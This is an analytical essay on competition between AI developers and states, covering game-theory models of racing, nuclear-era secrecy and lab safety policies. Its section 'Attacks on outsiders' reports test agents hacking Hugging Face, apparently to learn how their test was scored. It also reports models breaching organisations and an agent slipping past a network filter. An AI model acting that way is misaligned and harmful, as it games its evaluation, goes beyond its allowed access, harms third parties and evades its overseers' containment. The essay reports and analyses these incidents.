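In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts on the safety threshold with its rival slightly behind. If the rival is willing to pace, the leader slows, the rival catches up and both stay safe for good. If the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. That 1.5 per cent difference is enough to keep both firms racing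 towards a disaster neither wants. Each firm can see exactly what the other is doing in both cases, so visibility makes restraint possible here but doesn't guarantee it.

Restraint is harder when firms see each other's progress late. Firms use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new capability only after a lag, L. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. The rival's threat to start racing can still deter this if the lag is short enough. Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag.

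That longest lag depends heavily on the danger. With a constant hazard and the example's values of α, β, g and the discount rate (3), Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Firms facing a moderate danger therefore need to see each other's progress much sooner than firms facing a severe one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR, which assesses frontier models, could shorten the lag by tracking internal research. They probably understate the value of this tracking, because they assume that an AI model creates no danger until its developer deploys it.

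### Waiting for the other side to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins from this exchange and studies two firms that cannot restart once they stop. In their model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

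If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain level of capability. A firm that stops at that level knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too, because a bigger lead is no longer worth the added risk. Competition can still push the technology further than a monopolist would.

If news that a firm has stopped is slow to reach its rival, the firm that stops first loses ground while the rival keeps adding to the danger. When the average delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. When it is short, both eventually stop, although each would prefer to stop second. As the delay shrinks towards zero, so does the amount by which they overshoot the limit.

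Detecting a rival's actions faster can backfire when firms distrust each other. Two firms could plan to stop on the same date even if each thinks the other might be the kind that never stops. But if detection is fast, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, because it loses little by waiting. If both do this, neither stops. Even faster detection solves this problem, because a firm can then risk stopping first and respond quickly if its rival continues.

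In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firm will keep to a common stopping date. If news takes less than about 0.56 units on average, the firm will stop first. With any average delay in between, both firms race until disaster.

This trap exists only when trust is low. In the example, it disappears if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is above about 12 per cent. But the example assumes an extremely dangerous technology, with a hazard of 1 per unit of time. With a hazard of 0.6 and everything else unchanged, the same formulas give a threshold of about 42 per cent, so the trap could exist even with ordinary suspicion between rivals. The example's discount rate is also too low to meet one of the paper's conditions,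 so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### Publishing findings instead of watching rivals

Publication gives rivals the findings themselves, whereas observation only lets them see each other's progress. In the model of competing labs from the previous section, Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. Because the labs then share one frontier, research by any of them brings the end of the takeoff closer equally for all. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize.

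Full publication also removes the hazard externality. With three labs, an increase in one lab's research now moves the shared frontier a third as far as the same increase by all three would. This changes the total danger and the lab's own arrival date in the same proportion, so the lab weighs the whole danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. It accepts a month of delay on the same condition as under a common rule, V ≥ r. In Gan's calibration, average research falls to the same very low level as under that rule.

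Gan lists three ways real releases differ from this ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. A lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed that research up. And published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model also counts only the danger of catastrophic failure or loss of control, not deliberate misuse of published capabilities. A rule requiring publication would need enforcement, because a lab that secretly withholds a finding while everyone else publishes gets ahead of them all.

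Partial publication could be worse than none. Suppose two developers share enough to become equally capable, then finish their systems separately. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of zero means a safety level of zero, so disaster is certain. Gan's labs are also equally capable, but they avoid this because anything one discovers later also goes to the others. The danger depends on whether a developer can still get ahead by cutting corners after sharing its work.

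A narrower exchange might avoid this problem. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because both sides gain from continuing it. The side that is behind benefits without becoming an equal competitor in the dangerous technology.

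### A rival's position and a rival's conduct

The models conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because rivals learn different things in them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn where a rival stands and then make one final decision. They cannot reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one, so a narrow lead only gives them a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond, and fear of that response can restrain both. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and suggest extending their own model to cover agreements over time, in which states could benefit by making their actions depend on each other's behaviour.

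The single-choice models therefore best fit the end of a race, such as when two developers must each decide how many weeks to test a system whose release could decide the outcome. They also fit a wartime programme that commits early and learns little about its rival afterwards. If success still depends largely on luck, as in early research, the version with low decisiveness fits better, and openness about capability probably helps.

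Fudenberg and Koh's September model suits a longer contest, in which firms release a series of models and can slow down or speed up between releases. The model requires each firm to notice when a rival speeds up, before the rival gains a lasting lead. *Racing to Ruin* fits a permanent halt better than a temporary slowdown. Gan's result on publication applies to labs that share everything with each other and have no serious competitor outside the group, and no group of frontier developers meets that description today.

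Frontier developers currently see each other's positions better than each other's conduct. A released model shows roughly how capable its developer was when it finished training, but not how much testing was skipped or whether the developer has since sped up. A release can therefore reveal that a rival is close without giving either side a timely way to respond. An embedded evaluator could in principle confirm that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace without telling its rivals how capable its unreleased models are.

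## How fear and secrecy make a closed project dangerous

Governments tend to accept a closed project when they fear that a rival is ahead, but the project's secrecy can hide evidence that the fear is mistaken. The project may then continue after the original reason for it is gone, and the rival may respond with a secret project of its own. Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from the nuclear arms race.

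Secrecy stops people from knowing about something, whereas security stops them from stealing, copying or misusing it. A bank can have strong security even though everyone knows where it is and auditors read its accounts. Some of the benefits people expect from a closed project need secrecy, but others need only security.

### Overestimating the rival

Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb, feared that Germany would build one first. President Franklin Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) reports that Hitler decided against a German programme eight months later. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the labour and raw materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German scientist, also could not rule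 out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

The American missile build-up after 1957 rested on a similar fear, known as the "missile gap". Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled that in 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. That many could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. A later estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* put the number of Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1961 at 140 to 200. Air Force intelligence favoured the high end.

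In September 1961 a new estimate cut the number to between 10 and 25, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. That was still too high. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first generation of these missiles on only four launchers, all at one site. Belfield, following Ellsberg, dates the count of four to June 1961, but American analysts seem to have reached it only after September.

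Belfield gives two more examples, including one in which the Soviet Union made the mistake.

| What a government feared | What existed | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| A German atomic bomb | Research, but no large bomb programme after June 1942 | The United States built a bomb by 1945 |
| Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, 1954–57 | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and 93 ever built | The United States expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers |
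| 140 to 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 | Four first-generation launchers | The United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 |
| A secret American biological weapons programme after 1972 | None | The Soviet Union built the largest such programme in history |

Belfield chose these cases as warnings, so they do not show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. The essay also mentions an underestimate, when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build an atomic bomb and it needed only four. Some readers objected that the essay's judgment of the Manhattan Project relied on hindsight. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew, but argued that accurate information in 1942 would still have been valuable.

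Overestimates may be more common than underestimates, because people who want funding for a weapon gain when a rival looks frightening. Rendall and colleagues see a similar incentive today. Much of the lobbying that portrays China as an AI rival comes from the technology industry, which has privileged information and may gain from policies that favour competition.

A modest error in estimating risk can change whether a government decides to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine a government that believes it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it. The government also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. But if the true chance of the rival building it were 9 per cent, holding back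 would be safer.

### Hiding the evidence

The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned from the Manhattan Project. In Ellsberg's account, which Belfield quotes, officials threatened to deport him if he told colleagues why. In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe, nearly three years after Hitler's decision.

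Secrecy doesn't fully explain this. A commenter on Belfield's essay pointed out that Rotblat acted on information available to the other scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but most of them stayed.

The missile gap is also a mixed case. Officials sidelined doubts from the Army and Navy, and they gave the 1961 estimate that disproved the gap a classification above Top Secret. Ellsberg later thought that his access to secret estimates had misled him by making him and his colleagues feel they understood the danger better than anyone outside. But the correction came from secret intelligence, and an American academic without a security clearance could not have counted Soviet missiles. The error could have been avoided if Moscow had been more open, whereas American openness would mainly have helped the correction spread.

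Outsiders may be better placed to judge a rival's progress in AI. Belfield suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where computing power goes and how much a government spends. These signs could show whether a large project exists, though not exactly what a hidden model can do.

Secrecy often works better against a country's own institutions than against its rival. Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, including the design of the plutonium bomb, which came from two separate sources. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes these leaks partly to weak counter-espionage, since several agencies shared the work and the project needed talented scientists too badly to be selective. It also finds that the project's leaders prioritized avoiding political oversight at home over catching spies. Soviet intelligence therefore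 knew far more about the bomb than most members of Congress did.

One argument for a state project is that it would protect AI models from theft. The need for protection is probably greater than it was for the bomb. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after it obtained the American design, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run it. But a project can guard its weights by restricting access to its computers, vetting its staff and monitoring copying, while still telling a legislature what its models can do.

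Research methods are harder to protect without secrecy, because anyone who understands a simple idea can repeat it. But secrecy may not protect them for long. Franck and colleagues thought it foolish to hope that secrecy could protect the United States for more than a few years. British scientists already knew most of the basic facts, Soviet scientists had understood the principles since 1940, and in peacetime the project's staff would scatter to universities. Franck's group thought other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima. Spying helped, although *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb within a few years without it.

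Even people with full access to the secrets disagreed about which ones mattered. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how it made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, supported publication partly because an approved account would show former staff and journalists what they could discuss. He thought the valuable secrets were the most advanced technical details. His critics argued that even a general outline would save a rival time, and the historian Michael Gordin thinks they were more right than Groves. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and filled many of its gaps with material stolen by spies. Neither Groves nor his critics yet knew how much the spies had taken.

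### Continuing after the reason has gone

The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, partly because the war with Japan had given it a second purpose. Yet many of its scientists had joined to stop Hitler, and Rotblat was the only one to resign after learning that there was no German bomb programme. Belfield thinks stopping such a project is probably harder than deciding not to begin one. The United States didn't slow its missile programme after the 1961 estimate either.

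Internal criticism had little effect. Franck and colleagues opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a public demonstration on a desert or barren island. Only six copies of this version of their report existed, and project officials inked out some of its sentences. Its recommendations did not persuade Secretary of War Henry Stimson or his advisers, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). Secretary of State James Byrnes also kept a petition by Szilard and about 70 other scientists from reaching President Harry Truman. The people in charge could therefore reject an objection, or stop it from going further, without answering it in public. More openness might not have changed the decision to use the bomb, but it would have exposed that decision to people who had no stake in the project.

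Supporters of a state project can rightly reply that a single authority has the power to stop, which competing firms lack, but this advantage doesn't require secrecy. In 1969 President Richard Nixon publicly announced the end of the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had the same authority, but he expanded his country's secret programme. Belfield attributes the difference partly to the political, military and industrial groups that had a stake in the Soviet programme and shaped how leaders saw the need for it. The two political systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much secrecy contributed, but it does suggest that the authority to stop is of little use if a leader's advisers all want to continue.

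### Provoking the rival

A secret project can frighten a rival even if its owners intend it only for defence. It can also alarm its own scientists. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the Manhattan Project, offered information to the Soviet Union partly because he feared that an American monopoly on the bomb would leave the Soviets open to blackmail. His communist beliefs were also a motive.

Franck and colleagues expected a similar loss of trust between governments. They argued that a country that secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to persuade others that it wanted such weapons abolished. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, describes secrecy about national programmes as a constant source of fear and friction.

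The Franck Report also makes one of the better arguments for secrecy. It says that if no international agreement was possible, the United States should delay revealing the bomb. Other countries would then start slowly, because they would not know that such a weapon worked, and the American lead would grow. This benefit does depend on secrecy, since a rival that learns of a successful demonstration knows its own effort is unlikely to be wasted. It also depends on the rival having no spies.

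Disclosure does not always calm a rival either. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech signalling that Washington knew there was no missile gap. Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He also treats the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever exploded as part of the response, but the test came only nine days after the speech, far too soon for such a weapon to have been built in response. Nixon's announcement about biological weapons failed because Soviet leaders assumed he was lying. Openness may not reassure a rival that expects deception and has no way to verify what it is told.

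Katzke and Futerman argue that a state race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. They start from two assumptions made by people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to overcome another country's nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Under these assumptions, rivals can keep pace with the leading project if they can steal from it, and have reason to attack before it succeeds if they can't.

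A leader could escape this dilemma in three ways, but each has a serious weakness:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do. In that case they aren't racing, and the leader has less reason to hurry.
- It might conceal its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because a rival could monitor energy use, supply chains, construction and the movements of researchers.
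- Its rivals might believe that they can still win. They would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

Extreme security has its own drawbacks. Isolation and surveillance could deter talented researchers from joining, and concentrating the work in one place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a government believes that its rival will hold back with probability p. It can expect 10p from holding back, and from racing it can expect

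2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better if p is greater than one ninth, or about 11 per cent. A government that dreaded falling behind would need more confidence. If being left behind were worth −20 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to about 72 per cent. Secrecy on either side makes that confidence harder to reach, so two governments that would both rather hold back may end up racing.

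This argument is less persuasive to people who reject its first assumption. If AI improves military power gradually, rivals have more time to catch up and less reason to attack. The argument is also weaker if preventive war is as unlikely as Rendall and colleagues think.

A state project would still have the benefit of ending competition between domestic firms, but it wouldn't need secrecy to do that. The firms would stop competing because one authority controlled their work, and a government could merge them openly.

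### Where the nuclear comparison fails

American officials often compare the AI race to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called it "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts one part of the analogy, the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

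However, a nuclear weapon kills when a leader orders its use, whereas Gibbons is concerned with people who misuse a model after its developer has released it. This difference favours a closed project, because a model that never leaves a guarded facility is much harder for criminals to misuse. The benefit comes from limiting who can use the model, so a government could achieve it while publishing a full account of the model's abilities and failures.

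Nuclear weapons also have an unusually sharp threshold. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has them or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world. AI's strategic value grows more continuously, so a country that reaches a given level of AI a few months late may lose much less than one without a bomb, unless AI capability jumps suddenly.

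Secrecy is more dangerous for AI than for the atomic bomb in other ways too. A bomb does nothing until someone uses it, but Katzke and Futerman note that superintelligence could act autonomously. A disaster could therefore begin inside the project before anyone outside knew that the system existed. A small team would also have more trouble finding its own mistakes. The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate whether their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what goals a model has learned.

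### Training advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has argued against training AGI in secret. He starts from the gap between the models a developer uses internally and those it has announced. In a secret project, only a few people would know how large that gap was. If the hidden models sped up AI research, each month without an announcement would hide more progress than the one before.

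Fear and secrecy would make alignment harder, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers outside the project would have to study weaker public models, which may fail in different ways from the hidden ones. The few researchers inside would work under pressure from leaders who believed a rival was close behind. They might also find it hard to tell whether their colleagues agreed with them or had stopped objecting.

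A government could reduce this problem by giving security clearances to independent experts, and it might recruit more of them than a single firm could. But insiders can be slow to correct mistakes. American estimates of Soviet missiles stayed far too high for about four years, while the takeoff in Gan's main scenario lasts only 18 months.

Kokotajlo's other concern is concentration of power. Katzke and Futerman make a similar case about a successful American project. If superintelligence could defeat foreign armies, whoever controlled it could probably defeat domestic opponents too, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. A leader who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to obey them. An AI system might obey one person, and outsiders could not check for this if they did not know the system existed. A safeguard such as an independent board would help only if it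 could inspect the project's most capable model, even one the project had not announced.

A private firm that keeps its best models for internal use is closed in the same sense. Its employees usually risk less by speaking out than Rotblat did, since a firm can dismiss or sue them but cannot deport them. But a legislature can demand answers from a government department, while a firm may have no legal duty to disclose anything about an unreleased model. A firm normally hides a model for a limited time because it wants to sell it, but it would have less reason to release the model if it became more valuable for building its successor than for serving customers.

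## How competition without limits makes private development dangerous

Competition can make a developer careless even when it understands the danger, because each precaution takes time that a rival may not spend. Much of what happened in 2025 and 2026 fits this account. Developers tied their safety promises to their rivals' behaviour and cited the race with China when they lobbied against regulation. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, and OpenAI held back a model, although no government had ordered them to.

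### Less time for testing

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call competitive pressure a risk amplifier. It makes other dangers, such as misuse, more likely by pushing firms to release systems before testing them properly.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests for and responds to dangerous capabilities. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023. Fortune (2025) described criticism that OpenAI no longer required tests for whether a model could spread disinformation. Shorter reviews aren't always worse, and OpenAI may have saved some of the time by automating tests.

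A more basic problem is that a developer may not be able to tell how dangerous its models are. In a post explaining changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk of helping someone make a weapon, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such a trial ends. Any fast-moving developer would have this problem, but competition makes it worse because a developer without rivals could wait for the results.

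### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pausing if its models outgrew those safeguards. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, and according to Firstpost it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

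Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now makes several promises that depend on what competitors do. The last row of this table is not in the policy and describes the case that the promises do not cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
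| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the normal situation under unrestrained competition. The first two promises also apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, but developers know little about each other's conduct. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which is an intention rather than a commitment.

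In February Anthropic tied "highly capable" to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July it clarified that a model would not meet this test if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. AI could therefore be doing much of the work of building its successors before the promises take effect.

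Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the world might become less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely. But the model assumes all labs are equally careful, so it doesn't cover what happens when the most careful one falls behind.

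Anthropic also had two reasons for the change that would have applied to a developer without competitors. It had found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, and it doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers.

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

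Checking the overall risk protects less than it seems to, because once one firm has released a dangerous system, a second may add little to the total. Each firm can then honestly conclude that relaxing its own safeguards makes no difference. If several firms reason this way, safeguards decline across the industry.

Competition has also spread some good practices. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost, and some rivals adopted similar filters. Rivals could copy these measures without falling behind. But Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, which might have made it lose its place in the race. It replaced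 the promise with a duty to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outsiders must review in some circumstances.

The change may have made future promises less credible. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges worthless. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company could slow its rivals by making a convincing commitment. A promise that the company can withdraw before it becomes burdensome does not meet that condition.

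### Lobbying and deregulation between states

Firms also use the race as an argument against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines what they told the White House in March 2025 as it prepared an AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that US state laws might undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

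Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, made a similar case to a House subcommittee. He urged Congress to set a national framework so that the United States could "win the computational revolution". One national law might be better than many state laws, but the United States had no binding federal rules on frontier AI to replace them.

Positions vary within the industry. In its submission, Anthropic endorsed American "dominance" in AI but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly. Its current policy recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of every relevant frontier developer.

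Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments have accepted the industry's reasoning. Their strategy, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," is to loosen the rules now, win the race, and deal with the risks afterwards. If every major power does this, they all give up protection without gaining a lasting lead.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on regulation of AI by individual states, but the ban never became law. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.

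The Chinese evidence is more mixed. China's final rules for generative AI, issued in July 2023, dropped the draft's general licensing requirement. But they kept security assessments and strict content controls, and Baidu had to hold back its Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. On Abiri's own account, China has loosened its rules less than the claim of mutual deregulation suggests.

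Abiri's main argument is that deregulation fails even as a national strategy, partly because leads in AI don't last. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of models by users' votes. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 per cent, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Users' votes may not reflect differences on difficult tasks, and these figures are almost two years old. A short lead makes speed less valuable, but it also leaves a careful country less time for safety work before its rival catches up.

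Abiri also disputes the belief that regulation greatly slows innovation. After Congress began reforming American drug regulation in 1992, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, while approvals rose. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost American banks more than $50 billion a year. The drug reforms show that clear rules can save firms time, but neither example is much evidence about pacing, which is meant to slow firms down.

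Abiri's last argument is that winning may not make a country safer. Rivals would acquire the same dangerous capabilities within months, and everyone would then have to live with AI that can help design biological weapons. He accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a year's lead gave a country a decisive advantage. Supporters of racing believe it would, especially if AI begins to automate its own research.

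Abiri shows that officials cite the race to justify deregulation, but not that the race causes it. Politicians who dislike regulation for other reasons would also find the argument useful. Even so, companies' and governments' excuses reinforce each other. Anthropic partly blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" for its change of policy, while governments say foreign competition prevents them from regulating.

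### Attacks on outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

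On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured, according to the Anadolu Agency. Some of those tests dated back to April. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer, the Associated Press reported.

Another incident occurred on 20 September, despite the changes OpenAI had made since July. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes how an agent in training found a gap in the company's network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

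OpenAI has since changed how it contains its models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, it now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the new system. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that a new central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

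The immediate causes of these incidents were ordinary errors, a misconfigured test or a missed gap in a filter, that a monopoly or a government laboratory could also have made. The clearest sign of competitive pressure would be a decision to skip a known safeguard to save time, and the published accounts describe no such decision. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack had shown its safety assumptions to be too weak, which suggests misjudgment more than haste.

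There is also some circumstantial evidence of haste. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. Isolating a computer from the internet is an old technique, so OpenAI could presumably have used it more strictly before July and accepted the delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether competition stopped it from doing so.

Competition without binding rules more clearly affects who bears the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided how dangerous their tests could be, and Hugging Face and the other victims had no say. In this small, recoverable example of the hazard externality, the victims bore some of the harm from experiments that mainly benefited the developers.

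### Pauses that nobody ordered

OpenAI also showed unusual restraint after the incidents. In August it said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its models for release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also holding back its largest planned training run. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said the work would wait until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there".

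After the September incident, OpenAI went further and stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. IT之家 reported that this halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved in the incident. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

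Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, even though it had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier. Whether a company has made such a pledge doesn't prove how careful it will be.

These pauses were sacrifices, but probably small ones. OpenAI's two halts lasted about 25 days in total, and the first stopped only part of its training. On Gan's assumptions, a lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3 to about 32 per cent if it falls 25 days behind two equal rivals. OpenAI's chance probably dropped by less, because Anthropic was also pausing some of its work that summer. OpenAI also began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, between the two halts.

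The firms also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that attacks other companies can lead to lawsuits and scare away customers, and a model that exceeds its authority is a poor product. OpenAI lost at least several weeks of sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which may have cost it more than the halts did, but releasing a faulty model could have cost even more.

The pauses therefore show that developers can hold back despite competition when the danger is obvious and some of it falls on them. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's account of pacing. A stronger test would be whether a developer would delay for many months while a rival kept going, or take a costly precaution against a danger that customers could not see. No developer did either in 2026.

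### Rivals as a check, and the case against state control

Having several independent companies helped expose the incidents. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause. Anthropic disclosed its breaches only after OpenAI's had become public, so OpenAI's embarrassment may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar failures or to admit them. A single closed project could have classified its investigation, and no competing laboratory would have had a reason to search its records.

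Several firms also spread power more widely than one state project would. Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even partial state ownership of AI firms would be dangerous, because officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and firms would compete for political favour instead of customers. In the late 1970s President Jimmy Carter asked the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the board was so devoted to protecting existing airlines that abolishing it was the only effective remedy.

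Thierer's other main concern is freedom of speech. The federal government has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. With similar stakes in AI companies, officials could pressure them over what their models tell people. The R Street Institute essay also warns that government control would discourage the private investment behind America's lead in technology.

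The argument about power is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, but it is less convincing as a defence of today's market. Thierer writes of "thousands of entrepreneurs", but only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and the people who run them could abuse power too. He also treats faster innovation as a benefit and says little about loss of control, where speed is part of the danger.

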